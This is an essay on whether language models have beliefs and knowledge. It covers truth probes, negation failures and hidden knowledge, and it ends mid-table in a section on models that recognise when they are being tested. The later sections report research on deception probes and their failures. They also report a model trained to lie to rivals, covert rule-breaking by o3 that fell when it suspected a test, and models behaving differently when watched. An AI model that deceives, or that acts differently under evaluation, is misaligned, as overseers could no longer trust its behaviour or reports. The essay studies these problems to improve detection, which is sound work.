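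A model's written-out reasoning already consists of sentences and sometimes states goals and probabilities, but it often misdescribes how the model reached its answer and leaves a lot out. Attitudes other than belief are especially hard to find. Researchers can train a probe with labels for which propositions are true and hope it finds something like belief, but they have no similar labels for what a model wants.

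### Why look inside for beliefs

Economists can measure how strongly someone believes something by paying her for accurate forecasts. If she announces a probability *x* of rain, they pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. If her real degree of belief is *q*, her expected payment is

1 − *q*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *q*)*x*²

This is highest when *x* = *q*, so she does best by being honest.

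Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers can't measure a language model's beliefs by offering it bets, because it can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can see and change everything inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They give four standards for calling such a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

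### Accuracy and its look-alikes

A belief-like state should be accurate on most questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because those beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require accuracy on every subject. Similarly, someone interpreting an unknown language would start with statements about whether it is raining before moving on to monetary policy.

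Azaria and Mitchell relied on classifier accuracy alone in their 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes their design. They gave two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, one statement at a time and recorded the activations at five of each model's 32 layers. They then trained a classifier with three hidden layers on the activations for statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. This design cannot establish the title's claim, because the researchers supplied the statements, and a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false.

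Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They noticed that the data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. It fell even when they had trained the classifier on some other negated sentences. The classifier had apparently learned something that correlates with truth only in sentences without a "not".

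Many other properties could mislead a probe in this way, because researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, and settled facts tend to be widely stated and accepted. Imagine a probe that learned only from examples like the first two rows of this table:

| Sentence and source | True | Commonly said | What this speaker would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", in an encyclopaedia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
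| "Paris is in Peru", in an encyclopaedia | No | No | No |
| "Ouagadougou has more inhabitants than Marseille", in an encyclopaedia | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The colour red enrages bulls", in an encyclopaedia | No | Yes | No |
| "Paris is in Peru", from a character who lies about every city | No | No | Yes |

The probe could have learned to track whether a sentence is true, whether people commonly say it, or whether the speaker would say it. We can test it on obscure truths and popular myths to distinguish truth from what people commonly say. We can also attribute the same sentence to an honest speaker and a liar to distinguish truth from what the speaker would say.

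If the model has come to believe the myth about bulls, a probe for its beliefs should mark the myth as true. The myth then can't show whether the probe is tracking what the model believes or what people say. A better test would use a popular claim that the model consistently rejects, however researchers word the question. A probe that marks this claim as true is tracking its popularity.

### Coherence

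A belief-like state should treat "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as equivalent. It should also be consistent across combinations, such as two facts joined by "and". Researchers can test this coherence even when they don't know the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

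Burns and colleagues used this idea to look for truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". A probe gives them probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ of being true, and training minimises

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from simply answering 0.5 every time.

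A probe can get a perfect score on this test without tracking truth. Suppose it gives the "yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "no" statement a probability of 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and does the reverse for all other questions. Both terms are then always zero, but the probe is only detecting animals. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can pass the test in this way. They also ran experiments in which unsupervised methods detected another prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expect later methods of this kind to have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

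The failures with negation turned out to be easier to fix. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed in *The Geometry of Truth* that a linear classifier trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic can work on other topics and on new types of statement. *Truth is Universal* (2024) explains why a classifier trained only on affirmative statements fails, using two directions in activation space:

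activation = topic average + *τ* *t*_G + *τp* *t*_P

Here *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. In affirmative statements, true and false differ by 2(*t*_G + *t*_P). A simple probe trained only on these reads along *t*_G + *t*_P. In negated statements, the difference is 2(*t*_G − *t*_P), so the probe's average score for true statements minus its average for false ones is

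2(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²)

If *t*_P is longer than *t*_G, this is negative, and the probe gets negated statements backwards.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement ranks above every true one. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, *t*_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation and *t*_G for about 10 per cent. The two were about equal at layer 12. By the middle layers, *t*_G was dominant and the probes worked on negated statements. In a larger model, Qwen3-32B, *Social Priors* (2026) reports a single direction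 with a perfect AUROC of 1.0 for both kinds of statement.

Coherence under negation is therefore possible, at least for simple facts, but other kinds of coherence can fail. Chalmers notes that the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still not name it when prompted about a tower in Rome.

### Uniformity

Herrmann and Levinstein also want the same decoding method to work across subjects. If it does, researchers can train a probe on geography and use it to find out what the model believes about questions nobody knows the answer to.

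Poulis and colleagues tested this with sentences about cities and with arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on single facts such as "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and". It worked much worse on sentences that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Training a probe on an easier counting task with two cities didn't help much. It scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore carried information about whether these harder sentences were true, but the probe trained on two cities couldn't detect it.

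The wording of the prompt also changed the results. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. The question also made some probes generalise better. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to simple facts without the question, but scored 0.96 on them with it.

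Other studies suggest limited uniformity. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and didn't compare the probes with the models' answers, so some failures on multi-step arithmetic may mean only that the model had no view about the answer.

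A model that doesn't represent truth uniformly may still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein call the uniformity standard pragmatic because researchers have little use for a state they can't find from one subject to the next. A model might track truth in many separate ways, or represent the truth of "A and B" at a later layer than the truth of "A". If researchers could predict where to look for each kind of sentence, the representation would still count as uniform.

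### Use

A belief should also help determine what the model does. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking models whether statements were true while shifting their activations along a supposed truth direction. If the shift reliably changes the models' answers, that is evidence that they use the direction to classify statements as true or false.

But beliefs affect much more than verdicts. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then push the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model switches to the newspaper, that suggests it was using the activation as a belief about umbrellas.

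Such tests are harder to design than tests for grammar, where researchers know that changing a subject from plural to singular should also change the verb. The effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. A model whose goal is to mislead someone also does better with true beliefs, but it will write very different things from an honest model. Nobody yet understands a large model's overall algorithm well enough to predict how a change in belief would affect its output across many tasks.

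### Deception probes in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has shifted from whether the statements a model reads are true to whether its own answers are honest. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that wasn't in the probes' training data. Some later studies found much lower scores. In one, probes averaged 0.376 outside their training domain after the models were trained further with reinforcement learning. A score below 0.5 does not by itself show that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

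*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows another way to get such a score. In its experimental game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user is either an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random between trials. A version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on this game with reinforcement learning until it answered falsely to every rival in the test.

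A truth probe trained only on trials with allies then scored 0.006 on trials with rivals, averaged over three training runs. But with allies, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same, so the probe could have learned to track either one. With rivals they are always opposites, which means that

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

A probe that scores 0.006 for the truth therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This is the same ambiguity as between the first and last columns of the table about Paris, and it has the same remedy. When Jayabahu trained probes on allies and rivals together, the probes scored 1.000 for the truth. They couldn't have computed the true bit from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone, because a linear probe can't compute whether exactly one of two conditions holds.

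The new probes also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. More importantly for belief, the prompt states the secret bit. The probes may be detecting a copy of it that the model has retained, and a model can retain a sentence without believing it. When the model had to infer the bit, none of the versions Jayabahu tested deceived reliably. Jayabahu therefore claims that the truth remains decodable, and makes no claim about whether the model believes or uses it.

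Another of Jayabahu's results shows that a good score on honest answers can reveal little about a probe. Two probes of Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified every test trial with an ally. On the same trials with a rival instead, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The probes differed only in that one was trained under the system prompt used in the test and the other under a different system prompt.

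*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) lists four possible reasons why deception probes are fragile. Changes of style may mask a real signal, the model may represent deception along several dimensions, the probe may detect something that merely accompanies deception, or its training data may be too narrow. Training on more varied styles raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar styles to 0.979 for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters and 0.983 for one with 27 billion. Narrow training data therefore seems to explain much of the probes' failure on unfamiliar styles. But the models in these experiments were following instructions to deceive, and the paper leaves open whether the results apply to models that deceive without being told to.

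*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes evidence that probes trained on pairs of instructions often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. These probes may be detecting a broader difference, such as the one between factual and creative writing. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites work suggesting that different forms of deception correspond to different directions in a model's activations. It also reports mixed results from comparisons between probes and monitors that read only the model's text. As of October 2026, probes can detect some kinds of deception very well, but nobody has shown that a single internal state marks what a model believes to be false across all kinds.

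### Belief as a pattern of acting and speaking

Some accounts of belief don't require such a state. According to dispositionalism, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to behave as if it were, for example by taking an umbrella and saying "yes" when someone asks. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour. Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together, since taking an umbrella is evidence of a belief about rain only if the person wants to stay dry.

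Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that a belief requires an internal state that has the right content and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate questions. They argue that there is strong evidence for representations in language models, because the models have internal states that carry information about the world, affect the output, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arose through a process of selection. They conclude that whether the models have stable dispositions to act is an open question.

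One objection is that a model only produces text, which seems a poor basis for attributing plans and goals to it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. Coding agents give stronger evidence, since they break a task into steps, write and test programs, and revise their plans when something fails. A natural explanation of this behavior is that the agent believes a certain file contains a bug and wants to fix it.

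Even this case has complications. A user sets the agent's main goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Training may also give them a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. The lack of memory seems the weakest objection, because people with severe amnesia still have beliefs, and a program could load saved notes into each new session.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss Grace Helton's argument that a believer must be able to change her mind in response to strong evidence. A deployed model can respond to new information within a conversation, so it might have occurrent beliefs that meet Helton's condition. Its standing representations may not meet it, because the model's weights are usually fixed.

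They regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. A small change in wording can lead a model to give a different answer, so it may be hard to find anything it is stably disposed to say or do. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, which raises the question of whose beliefs they are. Another is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The second reply needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because otherwise any inconsistency could count as a lie. A probe that met Herrmann and Levinstein's standards could provide that evidence.

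Researchers can test how far a disposition extends without finding a single truth direction in the model. They could ask the model which country Paris is in, have it plan a journey there, and have a user insist that Paris is in Germany, varying the wording and system prompt each time. If the model consistently corrects the user and plans a journey to France, a dispositionalist has good reason to say that it believes Paris is in France, even if no probe can find such a direction. If it answers the question correctly but plans a journey to Germany or accepts the user's claim, it has at most part of the belief on this account.

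## What it would take for a model to know

Even a model that believes Paris is in France may not know it, because a belief can be true by accident. People also use "know" for skills and, more loosely, for stored information. These uses require different evidence.

### Facts, skills and stored information

Knowing that Paris is in France is a relation to a proposition, whereas knowing how to ride a bicycle seems to be an ability. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that having an ability is not just a matter of knowing facts. A good chess player may be unable to explain her moves, and someone who can recite all the advice may play badly. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one.

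Language models can have a skill that doesn't depend on the facts they would state. For example, when researchers changed the line length Claude Sonnet 4.5 would report, its line breaks stayed the same. Models also sometimes explain correctly how to carry digits in a long multiplication and then get the multiplication wrong.

A system can also contain information without having either sort of knowledge. An encyclopaedia contains the name of Australia's capital but doesn't know it. An untrained network's activations carry full information about whether a multiplication in its prompt is correct, but the network doesn't know the answer either. Knowing something requires at least being able to apply the information when a question calls for it.

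### Five definitions and one capital city

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would mean for a language model. They also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists about the definitions and about whether language models can know anything.

The definitions are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia in ten wordings, and it answers "Canberra" nine times and "Sydney" once. She then asks the model whether Sydney is the capital, and it answers yes.

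| Definition | What it requires beyond a true answer | Verdict on the Canberra model |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | A belief that fits with the model's other beliefs, including what follows from it | Fails, because the model accepts that Sydney is the capital |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | A belief with a justification | Passes if nine out of ten is enough for belief and the model has good grounds |
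| Knowledge as a basic state (Timothy Williamson) | A state of knowing that is not built up from belief and other ingredients | The answers don't settle it |
| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | A belief that results from a good way of forming beliefs | Depends on how the model arrives at "Canberra" |
| Successful prediction (J. L. Austin) | Getting predictions about the matter right | Passes if one failure in ten is acceptable and the question about Sydney is left aside |

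The Canberra model clearly fails Sartwell's definition, even though that definition looks like the easiest to meet because it doesn't require a justification. Sartwell excludes lucky guesses by denying that they are beliefs, since a belief has to be connected with other things the person thinks. Fierro and colleagues therefore require a model to accept the consequences of what it believes. In their own example, about the platypus, Llama 3 similarly fails the true-belief definition but passes the justified and predictive ones.

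This requirement is too strong for people as well if taken literally, because nobody accepts everything that follows from their beliefs. Mathematicians, for example, accept axioms without having proved every theorem that follows from them. A reasonable version would cover only consequences that are one obvious step away, as "Sydney is not the capital" is from "Canberra is the capital".

Real models do fail at such steps. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 could answer questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but could name the famous child when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. When the prompt stated a fact in one direction, models could infer the other, but they could use facts stored in training mainly in one direction. This is a failure of standing knowledge, and a test that supplies the fact in the prompt would not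 detect it.

The nine correct answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. A model that correctly answers 70 per cent of all possible wordings would get at least nine out of ten right about 15 per cent of the time. Researchers also use different thresholds for knowledge. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) counts a name as known if the model produces it in any of three prompt formats. This suits the paper's aim of finding names that the model definitely can't recall, but it would be a generous definition of knowledge.

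### Learning from testimony and being right by luck

Philosophers disagree about what justification requires. Internalists require the believer to have access to her reasons. A model can write out reasons for answering "Canberra", but it may have produced the answer in some other way and composed the reasons afterwards. Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, ask instead whether the process that produced the belief usually produces true beliefs.

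*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that chatbots assert things without justification because their training rewards answers that people like. In one example, a model tells a user that it is 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. When the user objects, the model admits that it has no access to the time. Even if it had been 3:47, the model would not have known, because nothing connected its answer to a clock.

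The case of Canberra is different because many texts connect the model's answer to the facts about Australia, and such texts are usually right about capitals. DeVilling's claim that truth plays no part in the reward is also too strong, since raters give some weight to accuracy, and developers can train models on mathematics and programming tasks where a program checks the answer.

Learning from text is a kind of learning from testimony, which is also how most people know the capital of Australia. David Hume thought a listener needs evidence that her sources are reliable, while Thomas Reid thought she may trust them unless she has a reason not to. In pre-training, a model doesn't decide whom to trust, so a false claim that appears often in the text can influence it more than a true one that appears rarely.

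Repetition is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and each source is right 80 per cent of the time. One source makes its answer four times as likely as the alternative. Five independent sources that agree raise the odds to 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If four of the five copied the fifth, the odds are still only 4 to 1. A careful reader might notice the copying, but a model trained on all five texts may just become more confident.

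How reliable a process is also depends on how one describes it. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A model might correctly answer 60 per cent of all factual questions, 99 per cent of questions about national capitals, and 20 per cent of questions about the mayors of small towns. The figure for capitals seems the relevant one for judging its answer about Canberra, though someone could divide the questions further. Researchers can measure how a model's accuracy changes from one kind of question to the next, whereas the problem is mostly theoretical for people because nobody can ask them thousands of questions of each kind.

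A model can be right by luck. If it picks randomly among four options, it will be right a quarter of the time, and asking again with the options in a different order will usually show that it was guessing. A model can also be right consistently without knowing anything. The small model in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* said yes to every question about whether a conclusion followed, so it was right about all 600 valid conclusions, but it would also have said yes if they had been invalid. Its answers therefore don't meet the requirement in Nozick's theory of knowledge that a believer wouldn't have believed the proposition if it had been false.

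Facts that change over time raise a similar problem. Suppose a model correctly names a country's president from its training data. It would have given the same name if the president had resigned this morning. The model is like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock, except that its method usually works because presidents change infrequently.

The hardest cases are those Edmund Gettier described in 1963, in which a belief is justified but true only by luck. Suppose a usually reliable reference work confuses two footballers with the same name and lists the first as born in Leeds because the second was. By coincidence, the first was born there too. A model that learned his birthplace from this entry gives a true answer from a good source, but most philosophers would deny that it knows where he was born. Probing the trained model is unlikely to reveal the luck, because it arose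 in how the training data was produced.

### Right answers that a model never gives

A wrong answer doesn't always show that a model lacks the relevant information. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call it hidden knowledge when a model's internal states distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its outputs do. To compare the two, they score many candidate answers to the same question and calculate

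*K* = number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher / number of pairs of a right and a wrong answer

A model has perfect knowledge in this sense if every right answer scores above every wrong one. In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Scoring each answer by the model's probability of producing it ranked three pairs correctly. Scoring it by the probability that the model, when shown the answer, would call it true ranked five correctly. A linear probe on the model's internal states ranked all eight correctly.

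The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each question. In all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of question, the probe had a higher *K* than any score based on the outputs. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the candidates, and in 9 per cent of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer although the model had never produced it.

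This is better evidence than many probe results, because the words "Volvo B58" and "Volvo Buses" don't determine who made the bus. The probe learned from other questions, so it couldn't have learned the answer to this one. The information must have come largely from the model's weights, though some of it may be fairly general, such as that a French novelist's husband is likely to have a French name. But the wrong candidates came from the model's own attempts, and many of them would fit such expectations too.

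A preference for answers the model was likely to give can't easily explain the result either. The probe's correct training examples were the model's first-choice answers, and its incorrect ones came from more random sampling, so the probe might have learned only to detect likely answers. But then an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples would have ranked near the bottom.

It is less clear that the *model* knows these answers. People sometimes can't recall a name but recognise it at once, and we usually say that they knew it all along. The model shows something similar when it is better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one. But when the probe does better than the model's own judgement, the researchers' classifier is identifying the answer, and the model hasn't used the information to answer the question or to assess the candidate. Gekhman and colleagues also used a single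 wording for each question and acknowledge that they did not test related facts, so their "perfect knowledge" doesn't establish the coherent belief that Sartwell's definition requires.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether the internal information could improve a model's answers. They trained probes on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B on trivia questions, a probe at this position distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose very little on questions the model usually got right, but it rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model was usually wrong or split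 between different answers.

On Gekhman and colleagues' harder set of questions, a similar procedure raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32 per cent if the candidates had always included the right answer. Much of the information was therefore useless in practice, because the model never produced the answer that the probe would have chosen.

Some of the knowledge that probes find inside a model also shows in its output scores. For the model that always said yes, a probe on its internal states reached an AUROC of 0.964, not far above the 0.887 of its output scores. The model's accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent when its answer counted as "yes" only if its score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" by more than a threshold chosen using other logical structures. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect, mostly by moving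 its scores closer to the point where "yes" and "no" are equal. In a larger model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage in AUROC shrank to 0.008.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the ranking unchanged. But the paper that raises the threshold concern also raises one about tasks with longer answers. When its models wrote out logical conclusions, ten simple properties of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least about as well as probes did. Wrong answers were often fragments, which a reader could spot without access to the model's internals. The short names in Gekhman and colleagues' study offer fewer such clues.

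Removing knowledge from a model provides another kind of evidence. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to it. The adapted test uses a model's internal states to identify which of several answers it recognises. Across eight models, its accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87, where chance is 0.25. The test still detected recognition when models had been instructed or trained to hide what they knew. After unlearning, which is training designed to remove knowledge, the recognition signal fell to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer, which supports the claim that the signal depends on the stored fact. The test presents the right answer among the options, so it provides evidence of recognition but not of recall.

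These results justify saying that a model stores information that favours the right answer, even when it gives the wrong one. To know the answer, the model must also be able to use that information itself. It might show this ability when given a worked example, a different wording of the question or a chance to judge the answer. If only a trained probe can extract the answer, it is more accurate to say that the answer is decodable from the model.

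### Telling what it knows from what it doesn't

The modern study of whether models know what they know largely began with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers found that large models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated when the questions were suitably formatted, meaning that answers given 70 per cent probability were correct about 70 per cent of the time. The models could also judge whether their own sampled answers were correct. The researchers then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, and the models' confidence rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant document.

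A model can have well-calibrated scores and still mislead its users. DeVilling imagines one that answers 50 questions with 70 per cent confidence and gets 35 right, but states every answer as plain fact, so the uncertainty in its scores doesn't affect what it tells users. Orgad and colleagues found a related gap in Mistral 7B. When they asked the model whether its answers were true, it scored 0.66 on trivia and 0.45, slightly worse than chance, on questions about whom a pronoun refers to. Their best probes scored 0.85 and 0.92 respectively.

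Even a successful prediction of whether a model will answer correctly may not show that the model has special access to its own knowledge. An outsider can predict that most people won't know the mayor of a small town, because the question is hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for such access by training probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. On complete test sets, the model's own activations had little or no consistent advantage.

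But the models agreed with each other too often for this to be a fair test. On about 80 per cent of factual questions, both were right or both were wrong, so evidence about one model's success was also evidence about the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where the models differed. On factual questions, a model's own activations then had an advantage of about 5 per cent over the best alternative. On mathematics, they still had none. This difference makes sense if the difficulty of a calculation can mostly be seen from the question, while the facts a model has memorised depend on its training. The advantage on factual questions also grew in later layers, as we would expect if it came from retrieving memories.

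*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) describes a possible mechanism by which a model declines questions it can't answer. Using sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 models, the study identified features that were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others that were active for names it couldn't. The features worked across players, films, cities and songs. They also affect whether the model answers. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat model decline questions about people it could recall facts about, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent answers about people it couldn't.

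A model can, however, recognise a name without knowing the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper that he didn't write. They attribute the error to features that respond to familiar names, such as Karpathy's, and suppress the model's default tendency to say that it doesn't know. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) points to a broader version of this problem. When a model makes an error by recalling something associated with the subject, its internal states look like those behind a correct answer. A signal that shows whether the model has recalled something will therefore miss these errors.

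Another kind of self-knowledge is knowing where an answer came from. If a user supplies a document, the model might answer from the document or from what it learned in training. Brink and colleagues built a dataset in which only one of these sources was available for each answer. They removed a name from the passage if the model could recall it, and left it in if the model couldn't. Probes then identified the source with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, while classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67. This shows that a researcher can identify the source of an answer, but not that the model can.

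Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, had models read a one-sentence document and answer a factual question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. A model might work this out afterwards by rereading the document and checking whether it supports the answer. To test this, they replaced the document's stored intermediate results (its key-value cache) between the answer and the question about its source. In four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this never changed the reply about the source, although the models could quote the replacement document.

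The researchers then took two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris". The document in one run stated that Paris was the capital of France, and the document in the other was about something else. They moved the stored results for the question and answer from one run to the other without changing the document. Every reply then matched the run the stored results came from. So the replies depended on a trace of what had happened while the models were answering, much as a person's memory of reading something does, and not on an inference from the words in front of them.

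The trace may not record which source the model used. When the document contains the answer "Paris" and the model would have answered "Paris" without it, both sources were available, and Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate whether evidence was available from whether the model used it. They also kept only runs in which the model's original answer and reply were as expected, so the perfect scores don't measure how often such replies are accurate. In two of the models, adding or subtracting a direction in the stored results reversed at least 98.9 per cent of replies, so a model with an altered trace gives a false account of its own past, as a person with a false memory might.

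### The model knows it is being tested

Suppose a developer tests an AI assistant by giving it access to a fictional company's email and asking it to tidy up some files, which contain made-up evidence of fraud. The assistant finds the evidence and behaves impeccably, and someone says that it knew it was being tested. This is true only if the assistant believed it was in a test and the belief was not right by accident. Researchers have several kinds of evidence about such claims.

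The first comes from probes. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B could separate test prompts from prompts taken from real use. But test prompts often look different, and may contain lettered options, unusually tidy instructions or a company called Acme. A probe could detect these properties even if the model had never connected them with testing. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied the format and purpose of prompts separately, and found that probes mostly tracked the typical structure of benchmarks and didn't carry over to free-form prompts.

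Researchers can also ask the model. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. This is evidence that models can recognise tests when asked, but it doesn't show that they consider the possibility when nobody raises it, just as a person who could identify a forged banknote on request may accept one in a shop without checking it.

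An unprompted remark is better evidence of what happened on a particular occasion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model commented on being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. Every transcript came from a test, so these remarks were bound to be correct. A model that made them equally often in real conversations would also have been right every time in the audit, even though its remarks carried no information about whether it was being tested.

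The rate of false alarms matters even more because tests are rare compared with real use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are tests, and the model says it suspects a test in 13 per cent of the tests and 1 per cent of the real conversations. It is then right 13 times and wrong 99 times, so only about 12 per cent of its suspicions are correct. A system card that gives the rate for tests alone can't show whether the model is detecting tests or is generally suspicious. A model can also represent something without writing about it, so the absence of a remark doesn't show that the model failed to detect a test.

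Interventions can show whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and their rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But in its written reasoning, the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations connected with testing in Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased in some cases.

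In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, when it was in a test but not when it was in real use. This meant they knew what effect steering should have. Steering the model's activations could make it write code as if it were in real use, even when the prompt contained a sign that it was in a test. They had derived the steering direction from the model before this training, so the direction wasn't merely a switch for type hints that the training had created.

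Even a causal effect doesn't establish knowledge. A model that mistakes a real conversation for a test may behave differently because of that mistake, and suppressing the relevant state would again change what it does. The direction that researchers suppress may also carry something broader, such as caution or the sense that a situation is fictional. Each kind of evidence therefore supports a different claim:

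| Evidence | The strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe separates test prompts from real ones | The model's activations carry information that distinguishes these tests from these real conversations |
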